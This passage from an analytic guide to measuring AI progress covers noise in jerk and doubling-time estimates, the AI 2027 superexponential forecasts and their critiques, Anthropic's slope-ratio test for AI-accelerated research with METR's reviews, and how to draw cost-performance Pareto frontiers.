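The useful threshold is therefore 1, and a J_N between 0 and 1 can come from growth that is slower than exponential. But J_N can also fall below 1 while doubling times are still shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a path on which growth rates climb as AI takes over research, then level off near a maximum set by the speed of machines. Towards the end of the climb, growth rates still rise but by less each year, and J_N falls below 1 if they level off quickly enough.

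Both measures also require a scale with a true zero. The earlier invented record of 10, 12, 16 and 24 grew by 20%, 33% and 50% in successive years, which looks superexponential. Subtracting 8 from every score leaves 2, 4, 8 and 16, which doubles every year, but the jerk is still 2.

The ECI's zero is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, a record of 162 would become 62, J would rise by a factor of 2.6 and J_N would fall by the same factor. J_N also divides by acceleration, which is close to zero when progress is steady, so a small error in the acceleration can change J_N greatly.

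### How noise swamps the third derivative

Estimating speed requires at least a straight line, estimating acceleration a quadratic, and estimating jerk a cubic. For n evenly spaced records over T years, each with random noise of standard deviation s, the standard errors are approximately

speed: 3.5s/(T√n)

acceleration: 27s/(T²√n)

jerk: 317s/(T³√n)

The 13 ECI records from September 2024 to June 2026 span 1.74 years and scatter by about one point around a straight line. The table gives the standard errors for that series and for longer series with the same rate of new records.

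| Length of series | Records | Speed (points a year) | Acceleration (points a year²) | Jerk (points a year³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74 years | 13 | 0.55 | 2.5 | 17 |
| 3 years | 22 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 30 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 years | 37 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With 1.74 years of data, the jerk must be about 33 points a year³ to be two standard errors above zero. That would raise the acceleration by 57 points a year² over the window but move the records at most 1.5 points from the best-fitting quadratic, which ordinary scatter can easily do too.

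Fitting the three curves to Epoch's actual records shows how unstable the result is.

| Records used | Speed | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 14.2 | 2.6 | 28 |
| Without the first, o1-mini | 13.9 | 8.2 | 4 |
| Without the last, Claude Fable 5 | 14.0 | 2.7 | 49 |

The speed hardly changes. The jerk of 28 has a standard error of 13, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. Dropping one of the 13 records can move it to 4 or 49, depending on which is dropped. The full series starts with a weak model, o1-mini, followed by a six-point gain to o1, and the cubic fits that early jump as part of a smooth curve. The same cubic gives a J_N of about 60 in the middle of the window, 20 times the value for a hyperbola heading to infinity. That value reflects the index's arbitrary zero and small acceleration more than it reflects AI progress.

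Each 22% increase in the length of the series halves the standard error of the jerk, provided that records keep arriving at the same rate. The series would have to be about four years long to distinguish a jerk of 2 from zero. But if progress started at a steady 14 points a year and then had a jerk of 2, after four years the speed would be 30 points a year and the record would be 21 points above the old trend line. A test for acceleration would have detected the change much earlier.

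The four years of data must also be free of one-off jumps and changes in the mix of benchmarks, since either can look like jerk in a cubic fit. Extending the series back before September 2024 brings in the jumps to GPT-4 and o1. A clean series starting in September 2024 won't cover four years until September 2028.

### Testing whether doubling times shrink

For a quantity with a true zero, such as task length, a simpler test for superexponential growth needs only the second derivative of the logarithm. The analyst fits

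ln h = a + bt + ct²

to the record horizons h. The doubling time at date t is 0.693/(b + 2ct), so it shrinks if c is positive and lengthens if c is negative. The standard error of 2c follows the formula for acceleration above, with the scatter measured in logarithms.

Suppose horizons scatter by half a doubling around the curve and 15 records cover three years. The standard error of the acceleration is then 0.38 doublings per year². A speed-up from two doublings a year to four over those three years is an acceleration of 0.67, which is less than two standard errors. With 30 records over six years, the standard error is 0.07, and the same acceleration would be easy to detect.

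Errors in real horizon measurements are also not independent. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons were between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR's suite had only 14 tasks. A flaw in a few of those tasks would affect several records in a row, and testing more models wouldn't average out the error.

A positive c also doesn't prove that doubling times keep shrinking, since a single change in speed also makes c positive. Comparing overlapping windows can make that single change look like a steady decline in doubling time. Suppose a horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every three months for the next two years. With evenly spaced models, a line fitted from 2019 gives a doubling time of 5.5 months, a line from 2023 gives 3.5 and a line from 2024 gives 3. METR's doubling times for windows starting in those years have the same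 pattern.

An analyst can avoid this illusion by measuring the doubling time in at least three non-overlapping periods. If the doubling time falls from the first period to the second and then stays constant, one bend is enough to explain the data. Epoch's comparison of forecasting curves is a stricter test, because a superexponential curve has to predict later models better than a line with one bend does.

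### Why forecasters expect superexponential horizons

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 relied heavily on shrinking doubling times. Its time-horizon model started from 15 minutes at 80% success in April 2025. In the superexponential version with median settings, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings | Horizon | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
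|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | 131 work-years | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 30 | 134,000 work-years | 135 months | 43.1 months |

The doubling times form a geometric series that adds up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. That date would be the same for any starting horizon, even one second. The curve is a power of a hyperbola and has a J_N of 1.3. An exponential has a J_N of 1, so the dispute is over a difference of 0.3 in J_N, which current data can't measure precisely.

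If the logarithm of the horizon follows an upward-curving quadratic, doubling times shrink forever but the horizon is still finite on every date. The 10% rule is therefore a much stronger assumption than shrinking doubling times alone.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project gives two main arguments for superexponential growth in horizons. One is that an AI much more capable than humans would beat them at every task length, and so would have an infinite horizon. Reaching an infinite horizon with a finite amount of computing power requires faster than exponential growth. The other is that further doublings should come more easily once a model has general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, because very long tasks depend mostly on these skills. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialised knowledge than moving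 from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks does.

The argument from infinite horizons depends on how the test counts success. METR marks each attempt against a fixed standard, and people fail long tasks too. An AI could outperform people at every length and still fail half of all tasks above some length, which would give it a finite horizon. Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, growth could stay exponential for years before the curve starts to bend.

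The argument from general skills is about the next few doublings, so it is more useful for forecasting, but it lacks direct evidence. One commenter on the response asked how the group knows that tasks of 12 or 48 hours don't need abilities that shorter tasks never test.

The group expects time horizons to grow superexponentially, though not every measure of AI, because METR defines task length by how long people take. It measures growth against effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in algorithms, instead of against the calendar. If growth in effective computing power slowed, horizons could be superexponential in computing power while their doubling time in months stayed the same, so a chart of horizons by release date isn't enough to test the claim.

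*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes the group's newer model, which separates three influences on METR's trend. Slower growth in computing power, researchers and other inputs could bend the trend down. Automation of AI research could bend it up, and even without automation it could bend up if horizons become easier to double as they get longer. Users who reject this last assumption can choose an exponential or subexponential trend instead.

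Treating the two upward influences separately makes it easier to see where a forecast comes from, but estimating both from one series of horizons is hard because either could make the doubling time shrink.

### Objections to the superexponential curve

The critic titotal argued that the AI 2027 model gave too much weight to superexponential growth, that many different curves fit the past horizons about equally well, and that the model failed when run backwards to reproduce past data. The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit. It attributed the poor backward results largely to a bug in its code, and said that the superexponential version matched past horizons much better after the fix, while the exponential version matched them worse. It also admitted that the improvement was luck, because it hadn't run the model backwards before publishing.

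In the time-horizon version with one forecaster's settings, corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with some smaller improvements, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group nevertheless concluded that its original weight of 45% on superexponential growth had been too low. It based this on the conceptual arguments above, not on a better fit to the data.

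Other critics think the curve bends the opposite way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's 15 record models up to November 2025. Growth on this curve slows after its inflection point on June 6, 2025. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The researchers acknowledge that that comparison favours the S-curve. They minimised errors in the raw horizons, where the few longest horizons dominate, while METR minimised errors in the logarithms, where each doubling counts equally. They also tested the curve on the data they had fitted it to.

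New models soon performed better than the simple S-curve allowed. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that ceiling in February 2026, even at the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours.

Ge and her colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It uses separate S-curves for the contributions of the base model and of reasoning, and multiplies them together. The base curve inflects in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

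The researchers also prove that a product of many staggered S-curves can look like continuing exponential growth even as its growth rate falls because each component levels off. If this model is right, c should be negative, whereas the AI Futures Project expects it to be positive at long horizons. The sign of c can therefore help distinguish the two theories if the data include enough models released after mid-2026.

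### What recent horizons show

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, so the doubling time has fallen from about 7.6 months to 3.6. But it forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power and can no longer expand so quickly. The recent speed-up would then be temporary.

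The evidence changed direction several times within a year. In late 2025, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's response noted that GPT-5.1 Codex Max had put horizons back near the seven-month trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a doubling time of roughly 3.5 months for 2025 as a whole, followed by a big but unreliably measured jump at the start of 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member found the software engineering predictions they had made for 2026 on January 14 much too conservative about a month later.

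AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that two of the group's forecasters cut their estimates of the current doubling time in April 2026, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Part of the revision came from a change in measurement, because METR's new task suite gave a faster trend. A shorter current doubling time also doesn't show that the doubling time will keep shrinking. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added forecasting methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up its users' work, so its forecasts no longer depend on the time horizon alone.

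The AI 2027 settings allow a rough check of the 10% rule. Ten months after April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and the shrinking doubling time gives 78 minutes. METR's measurements for February 2026 were about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90 minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they fit both curves. The two forecasts don't differ by a factor of two until November 2026, after 19 months, when they are about 4.7 and 9.2 hours. If a model's success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's does, an 80% horizon that long implies a 50% horizon well beyond what METR's suite can measure reliably.

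## Judging from a slope ratio whether AI is speeding up AI research

A feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research would keep raising the pace of progress, while one unusually large model would raise it only temporarily. Anthropic's safety policy depends on this difference, and in April 2026 the company began tracking its progress with a slope ratio.

### The threshold and its wording

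Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the threshold as it stood in April. A model could meet it either by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by greatly speeding up AI progress, for example doubling its pace, by automating AI research.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the policy in force since July 2026 counts the pace as doubled when Anthropic makes two years of baseline progress in one year. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

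The July definition is easier to meet than Anthropic's April reading of the threshold, which asked whether AI alone had doubled the pace. If AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 and other improvements brought the total to 2, that would fall short on the April reading but could meet the July definition, which requires only that AI's part in the doubling be substantial. The July policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a forecast can be enough.

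Anthropic used that provision on November 10, 2026. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had judged that its newest model did not meet the threshold, and called that judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about models that don't exist yet. But Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it meant or how much acceleration it expects from them.

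The timing matters because the policy ties safeguards to the threshold. For example, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to search the records for threats from human or AI insiders. It admitted in the filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

### How Anthropic calculates the ratio

Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), and uses it in four steps.

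1. It estimates the capability of about 300 models from hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch's public data, while most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own.
2. For each Claude model it keeps the best-scoring setting, and it drops every model that did not beat all earlier Claude models.
3. It picks one of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and fits a line in two pieces.
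4. It divides the later slope by the earlier one.

The unofficial summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the slopes behind each ratio.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope is almost the same in every row, so nearly all the disagreement comes from the few models after the break. The ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Its greatest doubt was about the choice of benchmarks, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and only a few were useful for estimating the model's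 score precisely.

### How a few points change the ratio

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after the one for Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight records up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about 5.1 months ahead of trend.

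If Mythos Preview is the only model after the break, and the two pieces of the line meet at the breakpoint, the ratio is

ratio = 1 + (months ahead of trend)/(months since the breakpoint)

Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so the ratio is 1 + 5.1/2.0, or about 3.6. If Anthropic had released the same model, based on the same research, a month later, it would have been 4.1 months ahead after three months, for a ratio of 2.4. Releasing it a month before its actual date would have given a ratio of about 7.

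The published ratio of 4.28 is higher than 3.6 because the April slopes put Mythos Preview about 8.6 points above the earlier trend, if the two pieces of the fit meet at Opus 4.6. The revised fit nine days later put Mythos Preview almost three points closer to that trend.

Errors in the model's score have a similar effect. The table varies the distance by two points in each direction, which is roughly one standard deviation for a recent Claude model on Epoch's public index. The last column assumes that Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line.

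| Mythos Preview's distance above the line | Ratio, break at Opus 4.6 | Ratio, break at Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 points | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 5.8 points | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 7.8 points | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 makes the result less sensitive to error because the later segment is longer and has two models. A two-point error can still put the ratio above or below 2.

Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line, well within the error bars. Because it scored below Mythos Preview, the records-only rule excludes it and the ratio stays the same. Counting it as a second model after Opus 4.6 would cut the ratio from 3.6 to 2.3. Leaving it out is defensible because the frontier consists of the best models a company can build, but its score is still evidence about the cause of the acceleration. If better research methods had lifted Anthropic's whole range, a new Opus should have improved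 too. Opus 4.7 instead stayed on the old trend, which fits better with the idea that Mythos Preview stood out because of its size. However, the two releases were so close together that Opus 4.7 may have come too early to benefit from better methods.

### Why Anthropic credited human research

Anthropic accepted in April that its progress had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace.

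Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews. The people behind the advances Anthropic could identify said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic conceded that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive, so outsiders have to take it on trust.

The company also pointed out that the slope reflects past progress. Researchers built Mythos Preview with the help of earlier models, so any AI contribution to the bend would have come from those models. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview itself, but it doesn't show that AI contributed little.

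In the first weeks, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

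The remaining reason is that, although staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

Cotra uses a simple model that shows where this calculation is open to dispute. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, which researchers call compute multipliers because they have the same effect as extra compute. Suppose each accounted for half of the old pace. AI that speeds up only the methods then changes the overall pace to

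½ + ½ × L^a

L is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, and the exponent a is how strongly the discovery of methods responds to their work. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. For the pace to double, L^a has to be 3. Cotra treats labour and compute for experiments as equally important, so a is 0.5 and L has to be 9. If Anthropic's required value of L is about 40, a is 0.3.

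| Speed-up of researchers | Overall pace if a = 0.5 | Overall pace if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Both values of *a* support Anthropic's conclusion in April, when staff reported a fourfold gain. They lead to different conclusions for October, when users of its best internal model reported a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra thinks that about a tenfold gain would now be needed, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The October figure is close to that, but METR regards the staff figures as very weak evidence. Employees gave them in informal polls with little effort, and an individual's speed-up can differ from the company's.

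### METR's reviews

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and found its evidence on automated research inadequate. It criticised the staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on material that readers couldn't see.

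The same problem came up with the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also thought the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures, but no measure of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

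METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. Its staff saw figures on training, compute, staffing and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

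Anthropic's index was one of the main pieces of evidence. Globaia's visual explainer puts its slope at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate is much more robust than the April ones. The later segment covers a year instead of two months, so a two-point error in the last score changes the ratio by about 0.13 instead of 0.9. The segment also includes three internal models, which, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October.

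Based on the public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then continued at its old speed, as thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models also raised the estimated speed-up. Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in September, in the Opus 5.5 system card, and then at about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 mainly because it includes newer unreleased models.

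*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the ratio run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other companies. METR sees two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic may have been behind the frontier in 2025, so that part of its speed-up was catching up, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

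Epoch's public index offers a rough outside check. In its September 2026 table, Anthropic's models gained 13.3 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 22.4 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5. The ratio is 1.7, or between 1.3 and 2.0 across Fable 5's 90% interval. The frontier as a whole sped up much less, from about 18 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130, June 2024) and GPT-5 (150, August 2025) to about 19 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which Globaia lists at 174 in November 2026. Both comparisons use only a few models, but they suggest that catching up explains some of Anthropic's acceleration.

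METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. This could determine whether Anthropic has met its threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress made without much AI help. If that progress was 18 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would fall to 1.6.

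METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 if the contributions multiply, or 1.8 if they add. On METR's central estimate, Anthropic therefore passes the threshold under the July wording but falls short of the doubling from AI alone that it was looking for in April.

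METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI that assists researchers, with only some signs of autonomous contributions. This counts against Anthropic's judgment in the April system card that AI probably could not drive such acceleration without replacing many senior researchers or having extreme specialised skills.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 80% from the published report, and METR writes that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In the same statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised a report with the company's own analysis. Until that report appears, the public can't check METR's judgment.

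### What could identify the cause

A slope ratio compares the pace of progress in two periods, whatever caused the difference. Extra compute, more staff, new data or an accidentally slow baseline could each produce a ratio of 2. Anthropic therefore uses the ratio mainly to rule out a large speedup from AI, because if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI almost certainly hasn't doubled its pace. If progress has accelerated, the company needs other evidence to find the cause.

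Compute records could show how much progress comes from larger models and how much from better methods. A laboratory could train two models of the same size with the same compute, one with last year's methods and one with today's, and attribute any difference in their scores to the methods. Progress could also speed up without any help from AI if a company moved compute from safety work to capabilities research, because researchers there could run more experiments. According to Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between the two before METR had reached conclusions on it.

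Records of staff time could show whether AI's share of the work rose before or after the speed-up. Anthropic rated 378 kinds of research task and found that Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August. The bend in METR's series is in October 2025, when Claude must have led very little of the work. AI might already have been helping in smaller ways, but the order of events supports METR's view that other causes mattered at first. Claude did most of the rating. Its ratings matched the staff's exactly 59% of the time, while two employees rating the same task agreed 35% of the time.

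Output figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the code is as valuable per line as before and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

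The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams its newest models, limits others to models from a year earlier, and compares how long each group takes to reach a fixed result. This would measure the effect on productivity instead of relying on self-reports. However, the restricted teams would work more slowly, and they would benefit from the other teams' discoveries, which would make the measured effect too small. Varying the teams' compute as well would help estimate *a* in Cotra's formula, which is needed to convert faster researchers into faster progress.

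Later models will help distinguish a one-time jump from a feedback loop without an experiment. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who argue that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does, and that the lasting speed-up could be only 1.2 to 1.5 times if the jump came from one larger training run. In the AI Futures Project's model, 2027 would bring about two years of progress at today's pace and four to five in a feedback loop. If Anthropic's pace fell back from 29 points a year to 15, its new records would be 7 points below the steeper line after six months, a gap large enough to see despite the usual errors. A rise above 29 would favour the feedback loop, although it could have other causes.

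## Drawing the Pareto frontier between performance and cost

The slope ratio and the other measures of pace use only the best scores and ignore what they cost. But a developer can raise a system's score by using more computing power on each task. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks at $1 an attempt. If the developer runs it three times on each task and submits the majority answer, at least two of the runs will be right on 78% of tasks, provided the runs fail independently. The same model then raises the record by 8 points at three times the cost.

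In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7% within the benchmark's $10,000 budget and 87.5% with far more computing power. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the foundation then required every reported result to include its cost. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) calls accuracy scores without a cost "marketing, not science".

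### Finding the undominated systems

One system dominates another if it costs no more, scores no lower, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates.

1. Measure each system's score and average cost per task under the same conditions.
2. Sort the systems by cost, cheapest first. If two cost the same, put the higher score first.
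3. Go down the list and keep each system that scores higher than every cheaper one.

The frontier is the running maximum used for the record series, with systems ordered by cost instead of release date. The table shows an example with five invented systems.

| System | Cost per task | Score | Best score among cheaper systems | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.05 | 40% | | yes |
| B | $0.20 | 55% | 40% | yes |
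| C | $0.50 | 52% | 55% | no |
| D | $1.00 | 70% | 55% | yes |
| E | $8.00 | 74% | 70% | yes |

B dominates C, which costs more than twice as much and scores three points lower. E stays on the frontier even though its last four points raise the cost eightfold, because the procedure includes no test of whether a gain is worth its price.

The first step is the hardest because published results rarely come from the same conditions. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that only two of the nine agent benchmarks they planned to use had earlier results for four or more of their chosen models with the same agent software. They therefore ran nine models through a shared system, spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. They also found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, so an analyst should record the provider and date along with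 the cost.

### What counts as cost

Companies sell access to models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Kapoor and colleagues list prices from $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task because models use very different numbers of tokens. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that uses 5,000 of them costs $0.05 per task, while one priced at $2 that uses 60,000 costs $0.12.

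Artificial Analysis publishes both a blended price and a cost per task. The blended price averages the prices of cached input, new input and output tokens, weighted 7:2:1, which makes price lists easier to compare. Cached input is text that the provider has recently processed and usually sells at a discount. The cost per task multiplies each price by the number of tokens the model used, so it is the right figure for a frontier chart.

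Even the cheapest tasks can use many tokens. Willison reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, and about $0.028 per task on Artificial Analysis's chart. At those prices, the average task must use at least 100,000 tokens.

The analyst also has to choose between the price a customer pays and the developer's own cost of running the model. ARC Prize uses retail prices, which are public and match what a buyer would spend, but a discount moves a system to the left on the chart without any change in the technology. Kapoor and colleagues therefore draw a second frontier in tokens, which price changes don't affect. This frontier is a poor guide to how much computing power a system uses, though, because a large model uses more per token than a small one, and models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

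An unreleased model may have no price. ARC Prize had to estimate the o3 preview's cost from another model's prices, and later decided that o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time, was a closer match. This raised its estimate to possibly $30,000 per task, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.

Cost comparisons between models and people depend even more on how cost is defined. When ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-3, it paid them about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It also calculated that the energy used by a participant's brain would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity, about 19,000 times less. Analysts who price models at market rates should do the same for people's time.

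### Reasoning effort as separate points

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Each setting has its own cost and score, so it should be a separate point on the chart. Here are ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, with the cost of the whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: cost | Standard harness: score | Provider adapter: cost | Provider adapter: score |
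|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49,791 | 35.2% | $23,457 | 96.7% |
| Low | $38,166 | 17.5% | $21,298 | 98.0% |
| Medium | $48,090 | 38.6% | $19,285 | 98.4% |
| High | $40,705 | 54.8% | $18,817 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | $37,317 | 59.3% | $18,147 | 98.4% |
| Max | $26,098 | 62.7% | $17,332 | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, the frontier is a single point because maximum effort had both the highest score and the lowest cost, about half that of running Astra without reasoning. Maximum effort probably cost less because a model that understands a game needs fewer moves, and each move is a paid request. On the provider adapter, the frontier has two points. Maximum effort scored 98.6% for $17,332, and high effort scored 1.3 points more for another $1,485.

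Like record series, frontiers have to be separate for the two harnesses. On a combined chart, every adapter result would dominate every Standard result.

More reasoning usually costs more and eventually stops helping. In its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize connects the points for a model's different reasoning levels and reports that the lines typically level off. Kapoor and colleagues tested three models at two settings each and found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. The highest setting can therefore be the best, the cheapest or neither, and an analyst has to run several settings to find out.

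Five later releases scored between 96.4% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only GPT-6.2 beat Astra's best score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores without costs, so an analyst can't place the newer systems on the frontier. On a saturated benchmark, only cost separates the leaders. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, ten entries share the top score of 98.5%, and the frontier keeps only the cheapest.

### Steps, mixtures and logarithmic axes

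The procedure above gives a stepped frontier. Someone with $0.60 to spend per task can afford system B but not system D, and gets a score of 55%. The score stays at that level until the budget reaches $1.

A buyer with many tasks can do better by mixing systems. Sending a random half of the tasks to B and the other half to D gives

cost = ½ × $0.20 + ½ × $1.00 = $0.60

score = ½ × 55% + ½ × 70% = 62.5%

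*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) uses this argument to draw the frontier as a convex hull, the outline made by joining the best systems with straight lines. Changing how tasks are split between two systems gives any point on the line joining them. The hull is a stricter test than the stepped frontier. A new system that scored 58% at $0.60 would be on the stepped frontier because it beats B, but the half-and-half mixture would score 4.5 points more at the same cost.

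The hull is better for deciding how to spend a budget on many tasks. The stepped frontier is more useful for judging what a single system can do, because a mixture of B and D never has more than a 70% chance of succeeding on a task chosen at random.

Most charts put cost on a logarithmic axis because costs vary widely. In ARC Prize's June 2025 table for ARC-AGI-1, they range from $0.002 to $200 per task. On a linear axis, all but the most expensive of the table's 14 systems would sit in the first 2% of the chart. But a logarithmic axis makes large differences in cost look small. The step from $1 to $8 is as wide as the step from $0.05 to $0.40, although the difference in dollars is 20 times as large.

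On a logarithmic cost axis, a straight line between two frontier points overstates the score of a mixture. The midpoint between B and D on that axis is $0.45, where the line passes through 62.5%, but a mixture costing $0.45 scores only 59.6%. An analyst who wants to show mixtures should calculate them in dollars and then plot the resulting curve.

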